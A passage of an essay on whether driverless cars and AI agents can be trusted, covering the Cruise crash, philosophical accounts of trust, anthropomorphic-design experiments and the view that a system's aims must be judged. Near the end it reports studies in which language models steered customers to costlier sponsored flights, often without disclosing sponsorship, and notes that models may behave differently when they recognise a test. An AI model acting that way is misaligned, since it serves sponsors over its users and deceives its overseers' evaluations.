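The Google Maps case supports only part of this explanation. The couple do appear to have misjudged the app's task. A spoken "turn left" may have encouraged that error, but a line on a map might have done so too. They then sued the company rather than blaming the voice, which is the right response under the reliance-only view.

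On this view, design and language should therefore remove the appearance of agency. A driverless taxi would have no name or personality, and its screen would identify the company that operates it. After a crash, the company would admit to releasing faulty software rather than say the car had misjudged a gap. Even the European guidelines partly support this, since they state that AI systems should not represent themselves to users as human.

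A driverless taxi does plan its route, so removing every suggestion of agency would go too far. But people would be wrong to infer from this planning that the taxi cares about its passengers, or that the taxi itself should answer for a crash. Hiding the planning would prevent this mistake but make the taxi harder to understand.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

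Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash, but none of them told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had expected the video to make this clear, and that internet problems had probably stopped officials from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false crash report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

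The software's error was a failure of reliability, which engineers could correct with an update. The company's silence did a different kind of damage because regulators and passengers rely on operators to report crashes. When an operator leaves out the worst part of one crash, they have reason to doubt its account of all the others. Improving the car would not have removed that doubt. The regulators could also hold the company to account by questioning it, fining it and withdrawing its permits.

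The Cruise case is good evidence that trust in a driverless car depends on trust in its operator. But it does not show that trust in the car itself is impossible, because someone who believed that people can trust both the car and its operator would have drawn the same lesson.

### Trusting a rope

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022) argues that trust does not require another agent. On his account, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold and to dismiss questions about whether it will. People can take this attitude towards a friend, a phone or the ground. Nguyen thinks they need it because they could not get much done while checking everything they depend on.

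Ordinary reliance is compatible with constant checking. Two owners of a supervised car may both rely on it to steer, one while watching the road and the other while watching a film. The most important difference between them is that only the second trusts the car, in Nguyen's sense of the word. His account also makes clear that this kind of trust can be a serious error when a car needs supervision.

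The account fits some relationships between people less well. It implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, although he owed them nothing. It also does not easily explain cases where people seem to trust someone but keep checking on them.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, compares the two kinds of account by asking which concept of trust would be more useful. He sets four tests: the concept should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, account for people's emotions when trust fails, and make sense of distrust.

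Viehoff points out that much broken trust does not amount to betrayal, which weakens the reliance-only view's apparent advantage in explaining emotions. He is slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online meeting does not appear, whereas a violinist whose bow fails during a concert may feel something much stronger than disappointment. He suggests that broken trust always involves surprise, the sudden reversal of an expectation, and that both people and objects can cause it.

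The example of the student is convincing evidence against treating a strong feeling of betrayal as the mark of trust. But surprise is a poor replacement, because a collapsing shelf is also surprising and, as Baier pointed out, it has wronged nobody. The annoyed teacher can fairly ask the absent student for an apology, but it would make no sense for the violinist to ask the bow for one.

Viehoff concludes that neither kind of account does clearly better on the four tests, provided that people know which one they are using. Nguyen's definition and Baier's describe different things, and both are worth noticing. Nguyen's is still compatible with the claim about responsibility, because a climber's unquestioning attitude toward a rope does not make the rope answerable for a fall.

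### The use of distrust

People mix the two concepts. They may call a car trustworthy because they have stopped worrying about it, then start to assume that it means well. Ryan and other critics take this confusion as a reason to restrict the word "trustworthy" to people. Viehoff replies that the confusion may be rarer than they suppose, and cites evidence that people who are willing to judge AI trustworthy are no more likely to hold it fully responsible. Where the confusion exists, teaching people a broader concept of trust would remove it just as effectively as restricting the word.

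His more original argument is about distrust. If machines are not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust them either, and a person who doubts one can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this is not enough. Large companies supply technology that is hard to understand and hard to avoid, and their aims may differ from those of its users. He wants users to be able to keep their distance from the technology, watch it closely and be angry about it. Public distrust may also push designers to do better.

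A defender of the reliance-only view can answer that people should distrust the company. A tenant whose landlord installs a face-recognition lock can distrust the landlord and the manufacturer, and can call the lock unreliable if it keeps shutting her out. That leaves very little for her to distrust in the lock itself. Viehoff's own account of how distrust helps also depends on designers responding to it, so anger directed only at the lock would achieve nothing.

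But sometimes the user does not know whom to distrust. An AI agent may combine one company's model with another's software and take its information from websites that neither controls. A user who notices that its recommendations oddly favour one airline has good reason to watch the agent closely, even before finding out who is to blame. The user's suspicion goes beyond unreliability, since the agent may be doing exactly what somebody intended.

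### Trustworthiness without good will

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) argue that an AI system can be trustworthy without having a mind, as long as it meets the obligations that come from its function. People already judge artefacts and organs by their functions. A heart ought to pump blood and is defective if it doesn't, even though hearts can't make promises. Similarly, a self-driving car ought to carry people without hitting anyone, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so. They use this idea to explain why policymakers ask for safety, justice and explainability in AI.

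This account answers Metzinger's charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, because it gives the phrase a clear meaning that does not depend on motives. It answers Ryan less well. A defective heart is not to blame for anything, so "ought" has a weaker sense here than it does for a person who has made a promise. It also matters who sets the function. If a company designs a shopping agent to favour sellers who pay, the agent fulfils its designed function by misleading its users. Calling it untrustworthy requires some further standard, such as what users have a right to expect of it.

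The philosopher Philip Nickel separates the two senses of "ought" in an account of medical AI that Viehoff finds promising. In Nickel's view, a doctor who gives a diagnostic program discretion over something valuable trusts the program and expects it to serve its purpose. If it fails, the doctor directs any blame at the designer. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, would not excuse the designer either, but disagrees about the word "trust" and holds that medical AI can only be relied on.

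Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument against calling AI trustworthy. According to this argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps to moral obligations, and AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they meet none of these conditions. The researchers agree that current AI meets none of them, but they think the conditions apply to people and need not apply to machines. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a shared core. Both involve vulnerability and uncertainty, and in both cases reliability is necessary but not sufficient.

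Zanotti and colleagues defend the term "trustworthy AI" because it covers more than accuracy. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Accuracy comes under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. A program that detects skin cancer may do very well in tests and still be so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues fear that policymakers would overlook the other requirements if they replaced the term with "reliable AI", as Ryan recommends.

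The worry is reasonable, but policymakers could avoid it by asking for AI that is reliable, fair and open to inspection. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that another word could be used, but they prefer "trust" because they think trust in people and trust in AI share a core. They illustrate this with someone who climbs an old ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber cannot be certain that Jessie will hold on, but has some assurance because she is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. For AI, they find a similar assurance in fairness, transparency and human oversight. The similarity is only partial, because Jessie herself has the obligation, while the obligation to keep an AI system fair belongs to the people who build and oversee it.

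### Whether the word changes anything

If Ryan is right that the word "trustworthy" misleads people, replacing it should change how they judge a machine. Dorsch and Deroy tested this in an online experiment, reported in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Scientific Reports, 2025). They recruited 617 people and excluded those who failed language or attention checks or were too old for the planned sample. That left 478 people, 241 randomly assigned to read about "trustworthy AI" and 237 to read about "reliable AI".

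Each group began with a definition, given in Dorsch and Deroy's 2024 preprint. Under both definitions, AI should obey the law. Trustworthy AI should also do the right thing for the right ethical reasons and "care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles", while reliable AI should be effective and consistent. Participants then read three short stories in which a car's AI changes the route to avoid traffic, parks in a tight space and steers around an obstacle. The groups' stories differed only in words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". After each story, participants rated from 1 to 5 how accountable and blameworthy the AI was, and how confident they would be in driving or learning to drive with it. Finally, they answered eight questions about automotive AI in general.

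Dorsch and Deroy predicted that the "trustworthy" group would hold the AI less accountable and blame it less, but they found no significant difference. Blame averaged 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group, and accountability averaged 3.47 and 3.53. Confidence, intention to use the technology and overall acceptance did not differ significantly either.

The groups differed on two of the eight general questions. Those who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that automotive AI would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). The first result is weak, because with eight questions there is a good chance of finding one such difference by luck. The second would remain significant after a standard correction for eight questions, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The second difference is also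 fairly large, with the odds of giving a higher rating about 1.6 times as great in the "trustworthy" group.

The label seems to have led people to attribute good will to a machine, which would support Ryan, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the definition they gave participants may have produced the effect. Participants had just read that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, and the attention check tested them on that statement. The experiment therefore cannot show what effect the word "trustworthy" would have by itself, on a brochure or a dashboard.

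Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers would lose nothing by switching to "reliable". That seems fair on the measures they used. There is less evidence that the switch would achieve what Ryan wants, because participants who read about "reliable" AI still rated its blame above the midpoint of the scale. Nothing went wrong in any of the three stories, and none of the questions were about the manufacturer. A more direct test would be to describe a crash and ask people to divide the blame between the car and its manufacturer.

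## The view that capable machines should be made to seem like agents

On the agent-like design view, designers should give a driverless taxi the name and personality that supporters of the reliance-only view would remove. Supporters of agent-like design think that people trust capable machines too little, that this undertrust does serious harm, and that human-like cues are an easy way to reduce it.

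### The cost of undertrust

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's taxis treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before driving on. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, so some taxis sat at intersections with their hazard lights on while human drivers honked and drove around them. Videos of the stopped taxis spread online, and a member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for a hearing.

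In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) uses this episode to argue that people hold machines to an unfair standard. No Waymo taxi crashed during the outage, and the company reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 junctions without working traffic lights. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and those deaths rarely make the news. Slotkin believes this double standard leads to more deaths because it slows the adoption of cars that, according to Waymo's figures, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

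Slotkin explains the double standard partly by people's opinion of their own driving. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare a driverless car with the excellent driver they imagine themselves to be. A car that is safer than the average driver can still seem worse to them than driving themselves. Better safety data may not change this because, in his view, being safe and feeling safe are separate problems.

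The harm from undertrust is easy to estimate if the injury rates are known. Let h be the chance of a serious injury on a trip with a human driver and m the chance on a trip in a driverless car. If people take n more trips in driverless cars instead of with human drivers, they avoid n × (h − m) serious injuries. Suppose that h is one in 100,000, m is one in 500,000, and the people of a city refuse 10 million driverless trips a year. Those trips cause 100 serious injuries with human drivers and would have caused 20 without them, so the refusals cost 80 injuries a year. If a name and a voice persuaded people to accept a tenth of the trips, they would prevent eight injuries a year for little more than the cost of recording the voice. (The benefit would be smaller, or might disappear, if the new passengers would otherwise have taken the train.)

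Slotkin's comparison leaves out one reasonable worry about the outage. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but many taxis running the same software can get stuck at once, possibly blocking a fire engine. A city official could therefore want a hearing even after accepting every figure in the essay.

### The experiment with Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley's *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) provides the best-known evidence that human-like cues increase trust in a car. They reasoned that people associate having a mind with competence, so a car that seems able to think should seem better at driving, just as a patient would trust a thoughtful doctor's diagnosis more than a thoughtless one's. They predicted greater trust in a machine's competence, whatever its purpose. They expected people to see a military robot that seemed able to plan as both more lethal and more sinister.

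One hundred people, with an average age of 26, used a driving simulator. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary car they drove themselves, an autonomous car that could control its steering and speed, or the same autonomous car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. In the plain autonomous car, an experimenter read a script that described the car's features and suggested when to use them, while in the other, Iris's voice delivered nearly the same script.

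After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated the car's mental capacities and how much they trusted it. Towards the end of a second drive, another vehicle pulled out in front of them, causing a crash that the researchers had designed to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. Only one participant, who was in the ordinary car, avoided it. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and 42 students rated how startled each participant looked on video. The researchers counted a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

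| Average score | Ordinary car | Plain autonomous car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Trust reported in the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

All of these scores except perceived mind are standardized, so zero is about the average for all participants. Overall trust, which combines the questionnaire with the reactions to the crash, was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris than for the plain autonomous car (d = 0.48). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the Iris group would show more trust than one from the other group about 63% of the time.

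Iris's drivers were clearly calmer in the crash than those in the plain autonomous car (d = 0.68), but the two groups did not differ significantly in the trust they reported on the questionnaire (p = 0.14). The paper's discussion nevertheless states that Iris's drivers "reported trusting their vehicle even more". In Slate (2014), Waytz told general readers that people trust a car more to drive competently as it gains human-like features, without separating the crash results from the questionnaire results.

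Calmness in a crash is a doubtful measure of trust. People in the plain autonomous car reported much more trust than people who drove themselves, yet they were no calmer when the other vehicle hit them. A pleasant voice might relax people without changing their opinion of the car's driving. Waytz and colleagues also added the name, gender and voice together, so the experiment can't show which cue had the effect.

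Participants attributed more of a mind to Iris than to the plain autonomous car (d = 0.65), and a statistical analysis suggested that perceived mind accounted for the increase in trust. But the four questions about the car's mind concerned its intelligence, awareness of its surroundings, ability to foresee events and skill at planning a route, all of which matter for driving. Someone who gave the car high marks may only have meant that it seemed good at driving, which would also explain why they trusted it to drive. Participants were not asked whether the car had emotions or could choose its own goals. The analysis also included the ordinary car, which could not steer itself and which participants naturally rated as less smart.

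People blamed Iris less than the plain autonomous car for the crash (d = 0.44). The blame score covered the car, its designers and its manufacturer. The other driver had caused the crash, so the lower blame was also more accurate. It would be more serious if a voice protected a manufacturer whose car was at fault, but the experiment did not include such a crash. General Motors paid for part of the research.

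### Later studies of talking cars

Later experiments, which were not exact replications of the one with Iris, gave less support to the view that machines should seem like agents. In *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed 147 people in the UK a short video from inside a self-driving car. The car overtakes a stopped bus, and a pedestrian steps out and suffers minor injuries. In some versions, the car introduced itself as Avia and spoke in the first person ("I am looking for opportunities to overtake"). In others, a voice gave the same information in the third person, or there was no speech. Some videos also included a small humanoid robot.

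Neither the style of speech nor the robot had a significant effect on trust, which the researchers measured with two questionnaires. The first-person voice made the car seem warmer and caused less discomfort. These were interim results from about half of the planned sample, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. The findings still resemble those for Iris, whose drivers were calmer but did not report significantly more trust.

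*Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2023) used a driving simulator to compare a plain interface of displays, alert tones and seat vibrations with a voice assistant and with a voice assistant that also appeared as a hologram. Participants played a game on a phone while the car drove, then had to take over, once with 60 seconds' notice and once with 10. They did not trust either assistant significantly more than the plain interface at any stage. *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) found in an experiment with 116 people that the effect of an assistant's human-likeness on trust depended on whether it was a physical object or an image on a screen.

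*Talking Cars, Doubtful Users* (Derakhshan, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, put people in a virtual-reality car that explained its important traffic decisions aloud. Questionnaires from 7,850 participants showed that the speech increased trust and made the car seem more useful, but reduced people's intention to use such a car. This is a different problem for the argument that undertrust does harm, because trust can save lives only if people use the cars. However, the car's speech consisted of explanations, so the result may not apply to a car that has only a name and a friendly manner.

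The evidence is more favourable for machines in general. *Talking body*, a 2024 paper on voices and bodies in social robots, cites two meta-analyses. One, covering 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust in robots. The other, covering robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, also found a positive effect. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review published in September 2026, found mixed results in experiments on human-like cues. Several of these cues had no effect on trust, or had an effect only under certain conditions. A designer who gives a car a name and a voice cannot count on people trusting it more.

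### A car with good intentions

Human-like cues might also work by making a machine seem well-meaning. Researchers at Ohio State University examined this possibility in four studies with a total of 3,937 people. In the first study, of 455 people, trust in self-driving technology predicted support for policies that favour it, even after the researchers controlled for perceived risks, perceived benefits and general feelings about the cars. But adding trust explained only 3% more of the variation in support than those factors did alone.

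In the second study, 1,691 people rated the competence and integrity of self-driving cars and of the companies that make them. The integrity questions asked whether they would trust the car or the company "to do the right thing" and to have good intentions. People who rated the car's integrity higher were more willing to ride in one, even after the researchers controlled for ratings of its competence. Ratings of the manufacturer's integrity made no significant difference. In a third study, 853 people answered the same questions about airplanes, and integrity ratings of the plane and its manufacturer did not predict willingness to fly.

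These results fit poorly with the reliance-only view, which holds that people should look for integrity in the company. But someone who agrees that a car has good intentions may be thinking of the engineers who programmed it. The contrast with airplanes is also hard to interpret, because planes have pilots and are far more familiar.

The fourth study was an experiment in which 938 people each read one of eight messages about a self-driving car or its manufacturer. Some messages described the car or company as having high integrity, meaning that it cared about passengers' safety, was open, and was concerned with the public interest. Others described it as having none of these qualities. The high-integrity messages produced more support for policies favoring self-driving cars (4.02 against 3.77 on a six-point scale) and a greater intention to use the cars (4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point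 scale). Unlike in the survey, the effect was about the same whether the message concerned the car or the company.

The differences are small, and because nobody read a neutral message, it is unclear how much of each difference came from praise and how much from criticism. Reading that a car does not care about its passengers' safety would put many people off, even if they had never thought a car could care about anything.

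The Ohio State researchers do not recommend telling the public that a car acts with integrity, which they call "clearly misleading". They suggest that a car could instead address passengers by name, ask whether they are comfortable, or give cyclists extra room and explain that it does so out of consideration. Passengers can learn more from some of these behaviors than from others. A car that gives cyclists extra room is driving more carefully around them, but a company can program any car to use a passenger's name, however it drives.

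### The same voice in a worse car

The main objection to this view is that a name and a voice carry no information about safety. A manufacturer could install Iris in a car that crashes twice as often, and it would seem just as trustworthy. In the example of the city, suppose the driverless cars cause a serious injury on one trip in 50,000, twice the human rate. Persuading people to take 1 million more trips in them would then cause 10 extra injuries a year instead of preventing eight.

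Some cues affect people differently even in the same car. The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes research in which people trusted an automated vehicle more when its voice matched their own, particularly in gender. The Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to trust the driving of a virtual driver called Bob if they thought he looked, acted and thought like them. If a man and a woman share a taxi with a female voice, it is equally safe for both of them, but the woman may trust it more. If she does, at least one of them trusts it too much or too little.

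Cues may also make people slower to correct a mistake. *Talking body* cites an experiment in which a "smiling voice" increased trust in a machine and kept it higher despite evidence that the machine was untrustworthy.

Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, objects more specifically that the assistant talking to the passenger is usually not the system that drives the car. The carmakers NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already offer virtual characters, mostly to control entertainment and similar functions, and Hardin expects them to start talking about the driving too. An assistant with no access to the driving system can only observe what the car does and guess why, much as another passenger could. But it speaks with the authority of the car, and if someone asks why the car braked, it may give a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the real cause.

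Hardin worries that passengers will depend too much on such an assistant and feel betrayed if they learn that it is separate from the driving system. This is a prediction, since researchers have not yet studied how people react to learning this. Connecting the two would make honest answers easier, but if a passenger complained that the car was too cautious, the assistant might make it drive more aggressively.

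### When reassurance is justified

Supporters of agent-like design can reply that companies should use these cues only in cars that have already proved safer than human drivers. A surgeon with an excellent record may speak gently to a frightened patient. The gentle manner is not evidence of skill, but the patient is worse off if fear makes them refuse an operation they need. Leaving out the voice would also influence passengers, because a silent car with an empty driver's seat may frighten them for reasons that also have little to do with its safety record.

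This is a good answer for a car with a well-established record, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever checks that record. Passengers who trust a taxi because of its voice would keep trusting it even if it became dangerous, so a regulator would have to notice the decline and take the taxi off the road. The passengers' safety would depend on the regulator's competence and honesty, as supporters of the reliance-only view would expect.

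A voice can also tell passengers something useful. *Information vs situation* (2025), an online study of 206 people, found that the amount of information a car shared affected their trust and comfort. The paper also describes a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which a car braked automatically. Drivers who heard the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better than those who heard only "The car is braking". Accurate information gives people a better reason for trust than a friendly tone does, but a car can provide it without having a name or a gender.

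The case for reassurance also depends on the passenger having nothing to supervise. In a driverless taxi that is safer than a human driver, extra trust mainly affects whether people get in, and too much trust does little harm. A supervised car is safe only while its driver watches the road, so a voice that relaxes the driver could cause the crashes that agent-like design is meant to prevent. Hardin cites a 2025 review, *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents*, as evidence that human-like assistants make drivers rely too heavily on driving automation. Participants with Iris looked away no more than those in the plain autonomous car, and both groups looked away less than 3% of the time. But they drove for only a few minutes in a laboratory, too short a time for most people to become bored.

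An AI agent that books trips is more like the supervised car, because its user can usually check the result. Distrusting such an agent wastes a few minutes on unnecessary checking but doesn't cause deaths. If a charming voice persuaded a traveller to stop checking an agent that gets one booking in 100 wrong, the traveller would be worse off at the costs assumed earlier, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than a human travel agent.

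## The view that a system's aims must be judged as well as its skill

An AI agent can book every trip without a mistake and still cost a traveller money if it prefers hotels that pay its maker. On the aims view, the traveller therefore has to ask whose interests the agent serves, especially if it makes many decisions on its own.

### Competence and alignment

The fullest statement of this view is *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), by six researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. The paper distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant has the skills its task requires. Alignment trust is the belief that it fits the user's values and interests. Alignment in this sense combines what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence and integrity.

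People can place either kind of trust in the assistant or in its developer. For a program that books flights, this gives four things to check:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It books the right flight on the right date. | It chooses the flight that suits the traveller, even if another airline pays a commission. |
| The developer | Its engineers can keep the traveller's card details secure. | It does not sell airlines a higher place in the assistant's recommendations. |

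A developer needs both skill and good motives to build a trustworthy assistant. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that learns from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health, and that gives persuasive but unsafe advice its developer never wanted. They treat this as misalignment, although it could equally count as incompetence.

The difference between a system's aims and its skill is clearer in their example of a holiday assistant. Its user thinks of it as a trusted friend, but the developer has designed it to favour flights and hotels from companies that pay for access.

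A supporter of the performance view could count each overpriced booking as an error. But people would think to measure overpricing only if they already suspected a conflict of interest, and a good record is weak evidence of what the assistant will do after its developer signs a contract with an airline.

### More choices, more room for other interests

Manzini and colleagues use "agency" to mean an assistant's ability to work out its own steps towards a user's general goal. Someone might ask an assistant to organize a birthday party and let it pay for the venue from their bank account. Suppose the party takes 12 purchases, and each time the assistant picks a supplier that pays the assistant's developer a commission and charges $15 more than an equally good competitor. The party goes well and no single bill looks wrong, but the user has overpaid by $180. If the user had chosen the suppliers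 and left only the payments to the assistant, its skill would have been almost all that mattered.

A lane-keeping system's task is to hold the car between two painted lines, and doing that well leaves it very little room to favour the manufacturer, or anyone else, over the driver. So the driver mainly needs to know how often it fails and in what conditions.

A robotaxi also chooses a route. Waymo tells passengers that its cars may change the route during a trip, sometimes making the trip a little longer. An essay from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, imagined advertisers paying for a car to take a dieter past fast-food restaurants, or a recovering alcoholic past a cluster of bars. A patent application, *Vehicle Routing Service for Autonomous Vehicle Ride Service* (2025), describes how a company could sell routes this way. The service finds several routes that meet its limits on time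 and distance, calculates what each is worth in bids from nearby businesses, and picks the most valuable.

The application shows that somebody has worked out the idea, but it is not evidence that any taxi company uses it. Passengers on such a route would arrive safely and roughly on time, and they could not easily tell why the car took it. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported at the end of November that Waymo's cars had stopped using highways again, which could lengthen a trip for reasons unrelated to advertising.

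An AI agent with access to someone's email has far more discretion. If its user asks it to deal with a broadband bill, it could pay, complain, accept an upgrade or switch providers. It also decides how much to tell the company. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that once an agent sends emails or changes files, users must judge whether it should have acted at all and whether the result is correct. A polite and accurate email can still reveal that the customer has no time to look for a better deal.

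### An experiment with sponsored flights

In 2024, Manzini and colleagues called the risks they described speculative because such highly capable assistants did not yet exist. Wu, Liu and colleagues have since tested the flight-booking case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). They had 23 language models act as a travel company's assistant, with standing instructions that suggested, but did not order, prioritizing certain airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

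Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers whose requests suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer customers. In related tests, the models rarely lied about the facts, so checking their statements for accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

The same instructions produced very different results, from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. This counts against attributing all of the behaviour to the company that wrote the instructions, as a supporter of the reliance-only view could. Someone who knew the company's aims would still have needed to know which model it used. The models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may behave differently. A model that behaved well in one respect could also behave badly in another. In a separate test, Claude 4.5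 Opus failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) extended the experiment by testing short prompts that users could add to their requests. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This defence is easy to use, but a user who believes the assistant is on their side has no reason to use it.

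### Three levels of evidence

Most users will never test an assistant for bias towards sponsors. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about the assistant's design and the developer's practices, as well as evidence from outside governance. Their examples concern AI assistants, but the same kinds of evidence suit vehicles.

They ask developers to test for misalignment throughout development, monitor the system after release, and study which features lead users to trust it too much. Engineers at a robotaxi company could plan thousands of trips twice, with and without payments from businesses, and check that the routes stay the same. Developers of a mail agent could put a sponsor's offer in a fake mailbox and see whether the agent favours the sponsor or gives away private details. They could also require the agent to ask before it sends a message or spends money. These measures cannot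 cover everything, because a released assistant will meet unexpected requests and other people's assistants, which may be competing with it for the same concert tickets.

Evidence about company practice includes published commitments, internal testing by teams independent of those building the product, and reports of problems after release. Manzini and colleagues favour claims precise enough to be proved false. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) describes one such claim, OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, label them clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Researchers could check that separation by comparing answers to the same questions with and without advertising.

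An *Appendix to Complaint* includes as exhibits the passenger safety plans that Waymo submitted to California's Public Utilities Commission in March 2025 and January 2026. Written plans like these give critics something definite to hold a company to. A robotaxi company could also state in writing that payments from businesses never affect its routes.

Companies may break such promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Manzini and colleagues therefore want regulators, auditors and standards bodies to check what developers do, and users to have a way to seek redress. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) warn that a few companies could come to control large parts of the transport system, and that without regulation their interests may diverge from the public's. American regulators already demand more incident reports from developers of automated vehicles than from ordinary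 drivers. But manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting safety standards, whereas Europe requires approval before sale.

Regulators' data can expose some conflicts of interest. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the California commission's figures to report that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides there in September, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those empty miles may suit the company better than they suit a crowded city. But an auditor would need the routing records and the company's contracts to find out whether advertisers influence the routes.

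An auditor of an AI agent would similarly need to see the agent's standing instructions and its maker's commercial agreements. When several companies supply parts of the agent, the auditor may need these from each company. Existing law covers part of the problem. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission objects to rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments.

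Users with more evidence need to take less on trust. But Manzini and colleagues leave open how much testing is enough, and whose interests a system should serve when people's interests conflict. A robotaxi that did whatever its passenger wanted might speed through a residential street, and a completely loyal mail agent could help its user deceive other people.

### Aims without a mind

One objection to judging a system's aims is that machines do not want anything. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people who talk with a language model instinctively, and wrongly, credit it with beliefs, desires and feelings like their own. Asking what an assistant aims at could encourage this mistake, which also leads people to treat the assistant as a friend.

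Manzini and colleagues agree that AI assistants have no motives or commitments and so cannot truly betray anyone, but they still need to explain how a machine can serve one interest rather than another. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) offers an explanation based on three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a person traces the effects of electrical inputs through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the person works through the program and assumes the machine will run it correctly. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

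The computer's opponent does better to adopt the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and knows the rules and the position, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it. The prediction is the same whether the opponent calls the goal a desire or part of the program. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it uses the idea of rational action without assuming that the machine has human feelings or consciousness.

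On this approach, an aim can be a result that a system keeps bringing about as circumstances change. Suppose a robotaxi service often sends its cars past a burger restaurant. If the routes shift when a rival pays more, and shift back when the rival stops paying, you can predict where the cars will go next by treating advertising revenue as the aim, even though nothing in them wants money. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes a bolder position, interpretationism, which holds that if beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well, this is evidence that the system really has them. Passengers can decide whether they trust the route without settling whether the system has beliefs and desires.

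Aims are often harder to identify than in the restaurant example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. An observer can safely assume a dog wants food, so the dog's behaviour shows where it believes the food is. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. An assistant that recommends an expensive flight may be favouring a sponsor, misreading the price or assuming the customer likes the airline.

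Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a general preference for certain airlines could not explain their results. But a system that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. The results in *Just Ask for a Table* also call for caution, because a tendency that almost disappears when the user adds a sentence or two is more like a default setting than a settled aim.

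### When a machine seems to have aims

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that everyday talk of what machines think or want is harmless as long as everyone understands it as shorthand. The paper advises more care with language models, which often behave like people but work very differently.

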